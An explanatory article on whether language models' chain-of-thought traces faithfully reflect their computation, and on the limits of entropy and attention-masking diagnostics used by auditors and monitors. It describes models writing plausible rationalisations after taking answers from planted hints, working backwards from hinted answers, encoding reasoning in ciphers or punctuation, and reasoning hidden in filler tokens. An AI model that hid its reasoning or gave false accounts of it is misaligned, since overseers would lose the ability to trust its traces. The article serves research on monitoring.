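# Chain-of-thought as evidence of a model's computation, and the difference between diagnostics and causal tests

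## What a reasoning trace is and how a prompt can reach an answer

A reasoning trace, or chain-of-thought, is the text that a language model writes before its final answer. For example, if a user asks how many apples a cafeteria has after it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more, a model may write "23 − 20 = 3, and 3 + 6 = 9" and then answer 9. Developers, safety researchers and outside auditors read such traces, often with the help of other models, to learn why a model did what it did. The trace is evidence of this only if the model used it to reach the answer. The model could also arrive at 9 in some other way and still write the same text.

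### How a model writes a trace

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vector through a series of layers that each revise it. The vector at one layer and one token position is called a hidden state. Qwen3-8B, a small open model used in several of the experiments below, has 36 layers.

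Attention is the step inside each layer that moves information between positions. At each position, the model computes weights over that position and all earlier ones, then mixes in information from their vectors in proportion to the weights. Information moves only forwards through the text, so positions in the trace can draw on the question but not the reverse. To avoid processing the whole text again for every new token, the model stores what attention needs from each position, called keys and values, in the KV cache.

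The model uses the top hidden state at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token. A decoding procedure picks either the most likely token (greedy decoding) or one drawn at random according to the probabilities (sampling), and adds it to the text. The model then runs again with that token as input. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) describes a trace as hidden computation turned into public tokens that later passes can reuse but may ignore.

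Trace and answer are therefore one continuous output, though many reasoning models put a marker at each end of the trace. *CausalFlip* (2026) gives the standard formula. If x is the prompt and z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on are the output tokens, the probability of the whole output is

p(z₁ | x) × p(z₂ | x, z₁) × p(z₃ | x, z₁, z₂) × …

The prompt x appears in every factor, including those for the answer tokens. The trace tokens also appear in the answer tokens' factors, but the formula does not require the answer's probabilities to vary with them.

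### Three routes from prompt to answer

The prompt can influence the answer through direct attention from the answer tokens to the prompt, through the hidden states at the trace positions, and through the written words of the trace.

The shortest route is direct attention. When the model is about to write its final 9, it can attend directly to the 23, the 20 and the 6 in the question and do the sum in the remaining layers. *From Reasoning to Answer* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured where attention goes in three small models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, which means they were trained on R1's outputs. On competition mathematics, the answer tokens gave substantial attention to the trace and relatively little to the question, perhaps because the questions were short and far from the answer. The balance varies between runs. Models often begin by restating the problem, as in "The cafeteria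 had 23 apples originally", and *Echoes as Anchors* (2026) compared attention to the restatement with attention to the original question over the first 32 answer tokens. Runs that ended in a wrong answer gave significantly more attention to the original question at 22 of those 32 positions.

The prompt can be essential even when attention to it is low. *Random Attention* (2026) studied saving memory by deleting entries from the KV cache, and found that deleting the prompt's entries was catastrophic but deleting the trace's entries at random was not. The deletions happened while the models were still reasoning, so the result concerns the whole process, not just the answer tokens.

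In the hidden-state route, attention carries information from the question into the hidden states at the trace's positions, starting with its first words. Those states may hold the 9 well before it appears in the trace, and the model can use them when it writes the answer. In that case the model has used the trace's positions without using its words.

The best demonstration that hidden states carry more information than the words they accompany comes from an engineering project. *MEMENTO* (Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trained models to pause during a long trace, summarise the latest block of reasoning in a short note, and drop the block from the cache. The model computes the note's hidden states while the full block is still in the cache. When the researchers recomputed those states without the block, keeping the text of the notes identical, accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 competition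 problems, fell from 66.1% to 50.8%. Some of that drop may have occurred because the model had not been trained with states computed this way.

A second experiment by Kontonis and colleagues avoids this difficulty. They planted a random five-digit passcode in one block and trained a probe, a small classifier, to recover the digits from the stored states of the notes. The text of the note on that block was unrelated to the passcode, yet the probe got 60–70% of the digits right, compared with 10% by chance. The probe still recovered 26.7% of the digits in Qwen3-8B and 23.0% in the larger Qwen3-32B from the next note, which the model wrote after the block was removed. It did no better than chance on a note that came before the passcode. The passcode was in the trace rather than the prompt, but attention handles both in the same way.

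A model's hidden states can lead to the right answer even when its written trace ends in a wrong one. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, copied single hidden states from runs with a trace into runs where the model had to answer an arithmetic problem immediately. For more than 99% of problems, including some where the written trace had ended in a wrong answer, at least one copied state led to the right one. "At least one" is a generous criterion, because they tried every trace token at about half the layers, but it is enough to establish that such states exist.

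Of the three routes, only the written words can carry information from a later layer back to an earlier one, as Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. When the decoding procedure picks "3" after "23 − 20 =", that token enters the next pass at the bottom layer, just as if the user had typed it. A result that first emerges at layer 30 can otherwise reach only the layers above it at later positions. A calculation with enough sequential steps must therefore pass through the text at some point. This argument doesn't apply to short problems like the apple sum, which has two steps that a capable model may well finish in a single pass.

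An auditor who reads the trace sees only its words. A bypass is any influence of the prompt on the answer that does not pass through those words, whether by direct attention to the prompt or through the hidden states at the trace positions. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) uses a simpler diagram with two paths, one from prompt to trace to answer and one straight from prompt to answer. The diagram has no separate arrow for the hidden states at the trace positions, and it is easy to mistake them for part of the readable trace.

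Measurements of attention have the same problem. *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026) found that, as a model writes its answer, its attention moves forward along the trace and keeps returning to a few key steps, such as the constraints of the problem and the final conclusion. We would expect this pattern equally whether the model was using the written steps or other information in the hidden states at those positions, because attention draws on vectors that hold both.

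Some bypass is normal, because a model has to refer back to the question to answer in the right units or the requested format. Bypass is a concern for an auditor when it determines what the answer is.

### Where the idea of auditing traces came from

Researchers introduced traces to make models perform better. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few examples with intermediate steps in the prompt, and the models wrote out steps of their own. The apple problem comes from their paper, where a model that answers directly gives 27 and a model that writes out the steps gives 9. With eight such examples, PaLM 540B, then Google's largest language model, set a new record on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Wei and colleagues noted a side benefit, that a trace offers "an interpretable window into the behavior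 of the model", but added in the same sentence that fully characterising the computation behind an answer remained an open question.

Two of their control experiments are relevant to the three routes. In one, the model wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning, which gave it extra token positions to compute over but no useful words. In the other, it wrote its reasoning after the answer. Both variants did about as well as no trace. For those models, extra positions alone helped little, and the content of the steps mattered on average, but this average doesn't show how a model reached any particular answer. *Bypassing the Rationale* (Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore, 2026) makes the general point that better performance with a trace does not imply that the computation depends on the trace's text.

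The proposal to use traces for oversight followed within months, in August 2022, when Tamera Lanham published a post on "externalized reasoning oversight" as a research direction for keeping language models aligned with human intentions. Interest grew after September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write long traces before answering. In July 2025 Korbak and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, argued for monitoring, in which an automated system reads a model's trace and flags signs of an intent to misbehave so that someone can block or review the action.

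They gave two reasons to expect this to work. Some tasks are too long for a model to complete without writing down intermediate results, and models tend to write out their reasoning on easier tasks anyway. They considered the second reason weaker because training can change a tendency. They also noted that developers usually reward reasoning models for their final answers and not for their traces, so a trace may contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers. In a November talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) described it as luck that models reason in natural language and not in opaque vectors. The hidden-state experiments above suggest that models do both, and Korbak and colleagues called traces incomplete representations of the reasoning process.

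### Faithful and plausible traces

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes between plausible and faithful explanations of language models in general, and the distinction applies directly to traces. A trace is plausible if a reader finds it convincing and faithful if it accurately reflects the computation that produced the answer, so a trace can be plausible without being faithful.

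Suppose the apple question ended with the remark "my teacher thinks it's 9". A model might take the 9 from the remark and still write "23 − 20 = 3, and 3 + 6 = 9". Every step of that trace is correct, but the trace gives a false account of where the answer came from. Such a trace is a post-hoc rationalisation, which justifies an answer already reached by other means. Experimenters have produced many of these by planting hints in prompts.

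Reading a trace carefully cannot establish whether the model used it to reach its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality measures only its plausibility, because people who could tell whether the explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Wei and colleagues, for example, read 50 traces that had led to correct answers and found all but two logically and mathematically sound. This is good evidence that the models could write valid arithmetic, but it doesn't show whether they used that arithmetic to get their answers.

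The harm an unfaithful trace can do depends on who relies on it. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome there, because it leads the judge to trust the prediction more than is warranted. Since any explanation simplifies and so loses information, they don't require perfect faithfulness. They propose treating it as a matter of degree, which may be high enough to be useful for one model, task or kind of input and too low for another.

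### Diagnostics and causal tests

Reading a reasoning trace is not enough, so researchers also use diagnostics and causal tests. A diagnostic is a measurement that correlates with a property of the computation but doesn't establish what caused the answer. A causal test changes one part of the process, holds the rest fixed and compares the result with a stated prediction.

Film subtitles correlate reliably with the dialogue but do not cause it. A viewer can follow the dialogue from them with the sound off, yet editing them does not change the film. *Bypass Observation* (2026) compares text that an observer generates from a model's layers to subtitles, and an ordinary trace to a draft written by the reasoner. A given trace could be either, and the way to find out is to edit it and see whether the answer changes.

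In the apple example, one could change the trace to "23 − 20 = 4", keep the question the same and let the model continue. If the answer depends on the written intermediate result, the model should answer 10. An answer of 9 is harder to interpret, because the model may have bypassed the trace, or it may have used the trace and corrected the error. A causal test needs a prediction, made in advance, that distinguishes between such possibilities.

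Zhang and colleagues provide both diagnostic and causal evidence. Their diagnostics are attention measurements, which can mislead. They found that some attention heads (the separate units that compute attention within a layer) spread their weight almost evenly over earlier tokens such as punctuation marks, so a long trace receives a large share of attention simply because it is long. Because strong attention does not guarantee that the answer depends on the trace, they also altered the hidden states at key trace positions, and this could flip the answer. The answers that flipped did depend on the hidden states at those positions. The test does not show how much of the relevant information was in the words of the trace, because the experimenters changed the hidden states rather than the words.

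Jia and colleagues call their measures of entropy, masking and gradients "diagnostics". They also hold that one cannot tell from a transcript alone whether a model needed its trace, and that finding out requires changing the trace and observing what happens to the answer.

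## Conditions a trace must meet to count as evidence

Jia and colleagues use three conditions to judge whether a model reached its answer through its trace, and a faithful trace has to meet all three. A trace is sufficient if it contains enough information to determine the answer. It is complete if the prompt adds little further information about the answer once the trace is known. It is necessary if changing the trace changes the answer.

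### Entropy and conditional mutual information

The definitions of sufficiency and completeness use entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If each possible answer a has probability p(a), the entropy of the answer is

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

where the sum runs over all possible answers. An answer that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of 1 bit, and an answer that is certain has an entropy of 0.

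The conditional entropy H(A | C) is the average uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the trace. To calculate it, one groups a model's runs by trace, takes the entropy of the answers within each group, and averages these entropies, weighted by group size. Sufficiency means that H(A | C) is low. Vague or off-topic traces are insufficient because they leave it high.

Conditional mutual information is the further drop in uncertainty when the reader also sees the prompt:

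I(P; A | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | P, C)

A trace is complete if the prompt adds almost nothing to a reader's ability to predict the answer once they have the trace. Suppose each word problem in a set includes a teacher's guess, and a model always writes "I'll go with the teacher" and then gives the teacher's number. That trace is neither sufficient nor complete, because it is the same every time and a reader needs the prompt to predict the answer.

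Both quantities describe a distribution over many prompts and runs, so a single transcript has no entropy. Necessity concerns what would happen to the answer if someone changed the trace, and it has no formula of this kind.

Full sufficiency implies completeness, although Jia and colleagues call the three conditions logically independent. Entropy is never negative, so I(P; A | C) cannot exceed H(A | C), which is zero when the trace is fully sufficient. A complete trace may still be insufficient. If a model writes something vague and then picks 0 or 1 at random, neither the trace nor the prompt helps predict the answer. The trace is complete because the prompt adds nothing to it, but it gives the reader no information about the answer.

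Necessity is independent of sufficiency and completeness. Suppose the prompt contains two random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The model writes the first bit in its trace, compares what it wrote with the second bit in the prompt, and answers 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Changing the bit in the trace always changes the answer, so the trace is necessary. But a reader who sees only the trace has one full bit of uncertainty about the answer, which the prompt would remove, so the trace is neither sufficient nor complete. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) uses the same arrangement to show how averages can hide a cause. Across many prompts, half the answers are 1 whether the experimenter sets the trace to 0 or to 1, so the effect appears only when the prompt is held fixed.

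### Three models with identical transcripts

A simpler case shows why transcripts cannot establish necessity. Each prompt contains one fair bit h, and the trace and the answer both state h. Model 1 copies its answer from the trace, Model 2 copies it from the prompt, and Model 3 copies it from the trace if there is one and otherwise from the prompt.

For each of the three models, half of the transcripts have a 0 in all three places and half have a 1 in all three, so the answer has an entropy of 1 bit. Anyone who knows the trace knows the answer, so H(A | C) = 0. The prompt can't add any information about the answer, so I(P; A | C) = 0. The traces are therefore perfectly sufficient and complete for all three models, even model 2, whose trace has no effect on its answer.

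| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with the trace as written | h | h | h |
| Answer with the bit in the trace flipped | opposite of h | h | opposite of h |
| Answer with the trace deleted | a guess | h | h |

The models differ only when the trace disagrees with the prompt or is missing. Neither ever happens in the transcripts, so collecting more transcripts would not help distinguish the models. Janzing and colleagues point out that, in general, one cannot learn from observation how a mechanism responds to combinations of causes that never occur, even if one knows which variables influence which. They also note that when one variable is a perfect copy of another, conditioning on the original makes the copy look irrelevant, however strong its influence. In model 1 the trace is a copy of the prompt, so I(C; A | P) is zero even though the answer comes entirely from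 the trace.

A value of I(P; A | C) well above zero is more informative, because it means that the prompt helps predict the answer even when the trace is known. The model computes its answer from only the prompt and the trace, so some of the prompt's influence must have reached the answer without going through the trace. The prompt can also influence the answer directly when the value is zero, as it does in model 2.

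*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, makes a similar distinction. Its behavioural standard requires the probabilities to form a chain, in which each step depends only on the one before. Its mechanistic standard requires the trace to carry the influence on the action, and verifying this takes controlled changes to the trace. Model 2 fully meets the behavioural standard, because its transcripts have probability p(P) × p(C | P) × p(A | C), even though its trace has no effect on A.

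Flipping the bit in the trace separates model 2 from the others, but deleting the trace harms only model 1. An experimenter who relied on deletion would wrongly conclude that model 3 does not use its trace. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) acknowledges that estimates from deleting steps are biased if the model detects that its reasoning is incomplete and compensates. But it argues that redundancy cannot explain very small deletion effects. It reports an effect of 0.1% for GPT-5.4 on a sentiment task and calculates that redundancy would require at least 1,000 independent routes to the answer. Model 3 has two routes and a deletion effect of zero, so the calculation does not hold for a model with a fallback.

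The choice of test also affects which traces count as post-hoc rationalisations. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, measure necessity by telling the model not to reason and checking how probable its original answer remains. By that measure model 3 looks like a rationaliser, although it takes its answer from the trace whenever it writes one. Deletion tests whether a model could have given the same answer without its trace, but an auditor looking for the source of a particular answer needs to know whether the model used the trace it wrote.

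### Rationalisations that state the answer

Many traces end by stating the answer. Any trace that does so reliably is sufficient and complete, regardless of what comes before the last line. The rationalised apple sum therefore meets both conditions, even though the model took its answer of 9 from the teacher's remark.

Jia and colleagues' example of a completeness failure is different. A misleading hint changes the model's answer but leaves the trace nearly unchanged, so the reasoning no longer leads to the answer. If the model had also rewritten the trace to support the hinted answer, the trace would have been complete.

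Such a rationalisation can even be necessary for the answer. The model might settle on 9 because of the remark, write out the sum, and then copy the 9 from its last line. Changing that line would change the answer, though the steps above it had no effect. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore apply a causal requirement to each step as well as to the reasoning as a whole. A step is irrelevant if one can replace it with its negation and still get the same answer.

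Testing whether each step is necessary can show how the trace affects the answer, but not how the model came to write the trace. Barez and colleagues describe a case from Lindsey and colleagues in which a model was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation with an intermediate value of 0.8, and an analysis of its internal states indicated that it had worked backwards from the 4 to find a value that would lead there. The final answer may well have depended on the 0.8, but the trace would still give a false account of why the model wrote that value.

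### The trace must work through its ordinary meaning

None of the three conditions depends on what the words mean. Entropy depends only on probabilities, so replacing each distinct trace with its own different text would leave H(A | C) and I(P; A | C) unchanged. Suppose model 1 wrote "the sky is clear" for 0 and "the grass is wet" for 1, and read its answer off that sentence. Its trace would be sufficient, complete and necessary, but an auditor would learn nothing from it. A trace therefore counts as evidence only if it also meets a fourth condition, that the model uses the words as a reader would understand them.

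Encoded reasoning violates this condition because the model puts a private code in the text. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues give the examples of a model that uses ordinary function words to stand for arithmetic operations, or stores digits in punctuation, spacing or capital letters. The model needs the trace, but a paraphrase with the same meaning would destroy the code.

*Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter model trained to reason in ROT-13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and to answer in plain English. On questions that needed intermediate facts, its encoded traces contained the right person's name 73.5% of the time and the right US state 83.7% of the time. The researchers had to train the model to do this because none of the open models they tried could reason coherently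 in the cipher from a prompt alone. A code that looks like normal prose would be harder to catch than ROT-13, which a reader can see is a code.

In internalised reasoning, a model reasons in its hidden states while processing text that does not express that reasoning. Wei and colleagues found in 2022 that a row of dots did not help their models, but it does help some newer ones. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) placed filler, such as dots or counting sequences, between a question and the answer. The filler raised the score of DeepSeek V3, a large open model, from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations.

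Brauer and colleagues also tested whether the hidden states at the filler positions affected the answer. They used 500 pairs of questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" The two questions in each pair had the same number to add but relied on different facts. For each pair, they copied the stored keys and values at 100 dots from one run (the source) into the other. The source run's answer rose from about 96th to about 11th in the model's ranking of possible outputs, and in 13% of pairs it became the model's answer. The dots were the same in both runs, so only the hidden states could have caused the change.

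Gains from filler alone would be weaker evidence. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* and found improvements of up to 13 percentage points. They caution that filler also changes token positions and attention patterns, so extra computation may not explain all of the gain.

A fixed row of dots is easy to recognise as filler. It is not sufficient because it carries no information about the answer, so H(A | C) equals H(A). A deletion test alone would still count the dots as necessary, because accuracy falls without them. Filler that reads like relevant reasoning and ends with the answer would be harder to detect.

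Several experiments show that models can perform well even when their traces have no valid meaning. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on synthetic word problems whose solutions a program can check step by step. Some models were trained on traces from other problems. They never wrote a valid trace, yet they correctly answered 82% of problems of the kinds seen in training. Most of their correct answers were on short problems. Accuracy was nearly perfect up to four operations but only 20% at fifteen, and on problems longer than those in training it was close to the roughly 15% a model would get by always answering zero. This fits Korbak and colleagues' argument that only long calculations must pass through the text.

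In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on traces swapped between mazes did about as well as models trained on correct traces, and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. The two studies got different results outside the training distribution, so the importance of valid steps probably varies by task. Both used small models trained on deliberately mismatched text, and neither shows that what ordinary reasoning models write has no effect on their answers. Puduppully and colleagues say that they did not measure faithfulness.

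Their control models, trained only on valid traces, may be more relevant to an auditor. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. More than half of those traces had correct syntax and arithmetic, and their only error was combining the wrong quantities, which a casual reader could easily miss.

The ordinary-meaning condition can be made precise by comparing what the model relies on with what the text presents as support. For each step, *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) identifies a minimal set of earlier steps from which it follows, given the question. The paper then measures how much the model's prediction of that step also depends on earlier text outside the set. In the apple trace, "3 + 6 = 9" follows from "23 − 20 = 3" and the question. If an unrelated earlier sentence also affected the model's prediction of the 9, that dependence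 would be unfaithful.

The method misses any shortcut from the question straight to the answer, because every quantity in it is conditional on the question. Its measures of dependence are zero for all three toy models.

### Accuracy and exhaustiveness

As Jacovi and Goldberg noted, every explanation loses information, so a faithful trace must be allowed to leave things out. Barez and colleagues require it to identify all the causally important factors and describe correctly how they relate, but not to report every internal operation. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) are more lenient. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, they argue that researchers who test whether models mention planted hints often mistake an incomplete account for an unfaithful one.

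A trace is accurate if its claims about the computation are true, and exhaustive if it includes everything that mattered. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to evaluate explanations of AI systems, calls these properties "nothing but the truth" and "the whole truth". Much of this literature uses "completeness" for the whole truth, but Jia and colleagues use that word differently. "I'll go with the teacher" shows what decided the answer, but it is not complete in their sense because it doesn't give the number. The rationalised apple sum is complete in their sense even though it doesn't mention the teacher.

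*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a later review, combines the two properties into one criterion because they are so hard to evaluate separately. The same difficulty arises with traces. A trace that gives only the apple sum is accurate but not exhaustive if the model did the sum and the teacher's remark merely made it more confident. The same trace is inaccurate if the model took the 9 from the remark without doing the sum. Zaman and Srivastava similarly concede that their own measure cannot distinguish a model that follows several routes and reports one from a model that follows a single route through the hint and doesn't mention it.

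Barez and colleagues give an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for 36 + 59. The model used some internal features that work like a lookup table and others that calculate. When asked how it had got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues class unreported shortcuts of this kind as "lossy, not false", but that is right only if the model also carried digits as it said; otherwise, its explanation was false.

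Accuracy and exhaustiveness are worth distinguishing, despite the difficulty, because they support different inferences. If traces are accurate, an auditor can believe one that mentions a shortcut. When a trace mentions no shortcut, the auditor can conclude that the model didn't take one only if traces are also exhaustive.

How much a faithful trace may omit depends on what a reader should be able to predict from it. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that a trace has enough detail if an observer could use it to reproduce the model's answer. This standard is too weak. The rationalised apple sum meets it, because any observer would get 9 from it, but it would mislead that observer about what the model answers when the teacher says 8. A stricter standard would require the reader to predict how the answer changes when the prompt changes. A trace could then leave out how the model recognised the digits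 or did the subtraction, but it would have to mention a remark that decided the answer.

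## Entropy and masking measures

The entropies defined above come from grouping a model's runs by trace. This grouping isn't possible with real traces, because they are long and almost never repeat word for word, so an auditor has to work from single transcripts. Jia and colleagues use another model's predictions to estimate sufficiency and block parts of the audited model's attention to estimate completeness and necessity.

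### Answer entropy under an outside reader

To measure sufficiency, Jia and colleagues feed the trace, without the prompt, to a separate language model q, the reference model. If q(a | C) is the probability that q then gives to answer a, the score is

H_q(A | C) = −Σ q(a | C) log q(a | C)

A low value means that q predicts the answer with high confidence from the trace. For example, q would put nearly all its probability on 9 given "23 − 20 = 3, and 3 + 6 = 9", but would spread it over many numbers given only "Let me work through this carefully".

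Using a separate model avoids circularity. The model that wrote a trace might recover its own answer from a private code or a habit of phrasing that other readers would miss. If a reference model can't decode these cues, its predictions would stay uncertain, which is the right result for an auditor who has to rely on the same words.

The score also depends on how well q reads. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, prove that for any predictor r,

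I(C; A) ≥ H(A) + E[log r(A | C)]

where E is the average over many runs. Since I(C; A) equals H(A) − H(A | C), this means that H(A | C) is at most the average of −log r(A | C), known as the predictor's log loss. A reader who reliably predicts the model's answers therefore proves that the traces contain the information. If the reader fails, the traces may be vague, or the reader may be too weak to follow them.

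H_q has no such guarantee, because entropy measures only how confident q is, while log loss depends on the probability q gave to the model's actual answer. Suppose a model writes the usual apple sum but answers 8 because of a teacher's remark. If q gives 9 a probability of 0.99 and 8 a probability of 0.01, its entropy is 0.08 bits and the trace looks sufficient, but its log loss on the actual answer is 6.6 bits. A misleading hint can produce this pattern if it changes the answer but not the trace, so an auditor should also check whether q's prediction matches the answer.

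A reader can also get the answer without following the reasoning. A capable q can solve the problem from its restatement at the start of the trace, or copy the answer from the last line. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, Papamichalis and Ruane (2026) fed shortened traces back to models and found that a quarter to a half of the resulting accuracy came from copying restated answers.

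H_q therefore describes what a particular reader could infer from the text, not how the audited model reached its answer. It would be close to zero for the rationalised apple sum.

### Blocking attention to the prompt or the trace

Measuring completeness and necessity requires access to the audited model. For a finished prompt P, trace C and answer A, Jia and colleagues compare the model's answer probabilities under three conditions. In the normal run, the answer tokens can attend to everything before them, which gives p(A | P, C). Blocking their attention to the prompt gives what the paper writes as p(A | C), and blocking their attention to the trace gives p(A | P).

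The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D_KL(p ‖ r) = Σ p(a) log [p(a) / r(a)]

It is zero when p and r are identical, never negative, and has no upper limit. It is not symmetric, so the order matters. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The two masked scores are

KL-DE = D_KL(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C))

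KL-Nec = D_KL(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P))

DE stands for direct effect. Jia and colleagues read a high KL-DE as a sign that the prompt influenced the answer directly, and a high KL-Nec as a sign that the answer depended on the trace.

The meaning of KL-DE depends on which attention the mask cuts. Jia and colleagues describe the mask as blocking the direct path from prompt to answer, and they give the equation for a training method that uses the same block. For every answer position i and prompt position j, they set the attention score to minus infinity, which makes the attention weight zero. The equation leaves attention from the trace to the prompt intact, so the hidden states at the trace positions contain information from the prompt, and the answer tokens can still attend to those states. The masked run is therefore conditioned on more than the words of the trace, despite the notation p(A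 | C).

*CASE* applies the same mask in every layer and attention head while a model writes its answer. It acknowledges that the states at the trace positions may retain information from the prompt, and it counts any such information as part of the trace's influence. For an auditor who sees only the words, that information bypasses the written trace, because it can affect the answer without appearing in the text.

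The paper also tested deleting the prompt before the answer, so that the model had to reprocess the trace's text without it. Masking gave better accuracy and faithfulness scores than deletion, even though the training data had included examples with the prompt removed. A likely explanation is that the original states held useful information that the text did not.

Suppose again that a model takes its 9 from the teacher's remark. If the answer token gets the 9 by attending to the remark, masking may change the answer and raise KL-DE. If the model copied the 9 into a hidden state at the start of the trace, the answer token can still attend to that state after masking, and KL-DE may be close to zero. A low score therefore means only that the model could give the same answer without direct attention to the prompt.

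The mask for KL-Nec removes both the trace's words and the hidden states at their positions, so the score has the same weaknesses as a deletion test. It may be high when the trace is only a row of dots, and low when the model can use the prompt instead.

KL-DE also does not directly estimate the conditional mutual information I(P; A | C). That quantity is also an average KL divergence, but it compares the model's answer probabilities for one prompt with their average over all the prompts that could have led to the same trace. A masked run instead shows what the network does with some of its connections cut. It could expose the toy model that copies its answer from the prompt, even though I(P; A | C) is zero for that model. *CASE* proves an upper bound on I(P; A | C) using a comparison closer to the definition, between the answers that different prompts produce with the same trace.

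Both masked scores have versions that replace the audited model with the reference model:

KL-DE_ref = D_KL(q(A | P, C) ‖ q(A | C))

KL-Nec_ref = D_KL(q(A | P, C) ‖ q(A | P))

These are useful when an auditor can read a model's outputs but cannot control its attention, as with most commercial services. The auditor gives the prompt, trace and answer to an open model, q, and applies the masks to q instead. But as Jia and colleagues point out, KL-Nec_ref measures whether q needs the trace. If q can do the apple sum unaided, the score will be close to zero even if the audited model relied on every written step. The score may also be high because q is weaker and needs the trace, even if the audited model wrote it as a rationalisation.

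### Why the masked scores are diagnostics

Although masking is an intervention, Jia and colleagues classify their scores as diagnostics, partly because the results depend on the reference model and the mask design. A score can change for several reasons unrelated to a shortcut.

One problem is that the mask removes legitimate uses of the prompt. If a multiple-choice question lists "B: 9 apples" and the trace ends with 9, the model has to use the options in the prompt to answer B. Blocking access to them may produce a high KL-DE even though the trace accurately describes the calculation.

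Another problem is that a model does not normally run with part of its attention missing. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, includes a check for this kind of problem in activation patching. It cites evidence that patched hidden states can fall outside the range of normal runs, and that some large effects are spurious because patching activates circuits the model would not otherwise use. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise that setting activations to zero or to an average tends to disturb a model more than replacing them with activations from another run. The same concern applies to blocking attention, which also removes information without substituting a natural alternative.

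The model may also compensate for a disabled component. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup attention heads that take over when researchers disable the usual ones, and cite a case where they restored about 0.7 of the lost effect. The score may therefore understate a route's importance because of compensation or overstate it because of a spurious disturbance, and an auditor cannot tell which has happened from the score alone.

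KL divergence also measures only how much the model's output changes, not how it changes. Masking the teacher's remark could produce the same KL-DE whether it moved the answer from 9 to 8 or made the model write nonsense. A causal test would require predicting the new answer in advance. Here the only prediction is that a model with more bypass should score higher, and there is no threshold above which a score counts as bypass.

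The scores can still reflect real differences between models. In an arithmetic task with hints, KL-DE generally separated models that Jia and colleagues trained with ordinary reinforcement learning from models they trained to rely less on the prompt. However, one of their training methods blocks the same attention as KL-DE. A model trained that way was trained to answer under the mask, so its low KL-DE is weaker evidence about how it answers without the mask.

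### When the answer is nearly certain

KL divergence is hardest to interpret when the model is almost sure of its answer. Suppose there are two possible answers and the normal run gives one of them probability p. Its odds are p / (1 − p), and the logarithm of the odds is its log-odds. If masking lowers the log-odds by δ, then

KL = log[p + (1 − p)e^δ] − (1 − p)δ

The table shows five starting points. In every row, masking divides the odds by 11, which lowers the log-odds by about 2.4.

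| Probability in the normal run | Probability in the masked run | Entropy of the normal run (nats) | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.989 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.056 | 0.071 |
| 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.325 | 0.453 |
| 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.673 | 0.650 |
| 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.693 | 0.593 |

The KL value is about nine times as large for an answer that starts at 0.60 as for one that starts at 0.99. An auditor comparing these scores might conclude that the first model relied far more on the prompt, although masking changed the log-odds by the same amount in both.

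Similar KL scores can also come from different outcomes. If an answer's probability falls from 0.60 to 0.40, the preferred answer changes and the KL is 0.081 nats. If it falls from 0.99 to 0.90, the preferred answer stays the same, but the KL is almost as large, at 0.071. A fall from 0.99 to 0.01 gives 4.5. In a set of near-certain answers, most scores may therefore be tiny while a few reversals account for most of the average.

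Jia and colleagues ran into this problem with a model they had trained to repair faulty programs. KL-DE depended strongly on the entropy of the answer in the normal run, but did not rise or fall steadily with it. They suggest that large values may partly reflect the instability of comparing sharply peaked distributions. In the table, a constant shift also produces such a pattern, since KL rises with entropy and then falls in the last row. KL-DE can therefore change even if reliance on the prompt does not. The table may not explain the repair model's results, because that model's answers were whole programs and their log-odds probably shifted by different amounts. The gradient measure varied much more smoothly over the same range, so Jia and colleagues made it their main measure.

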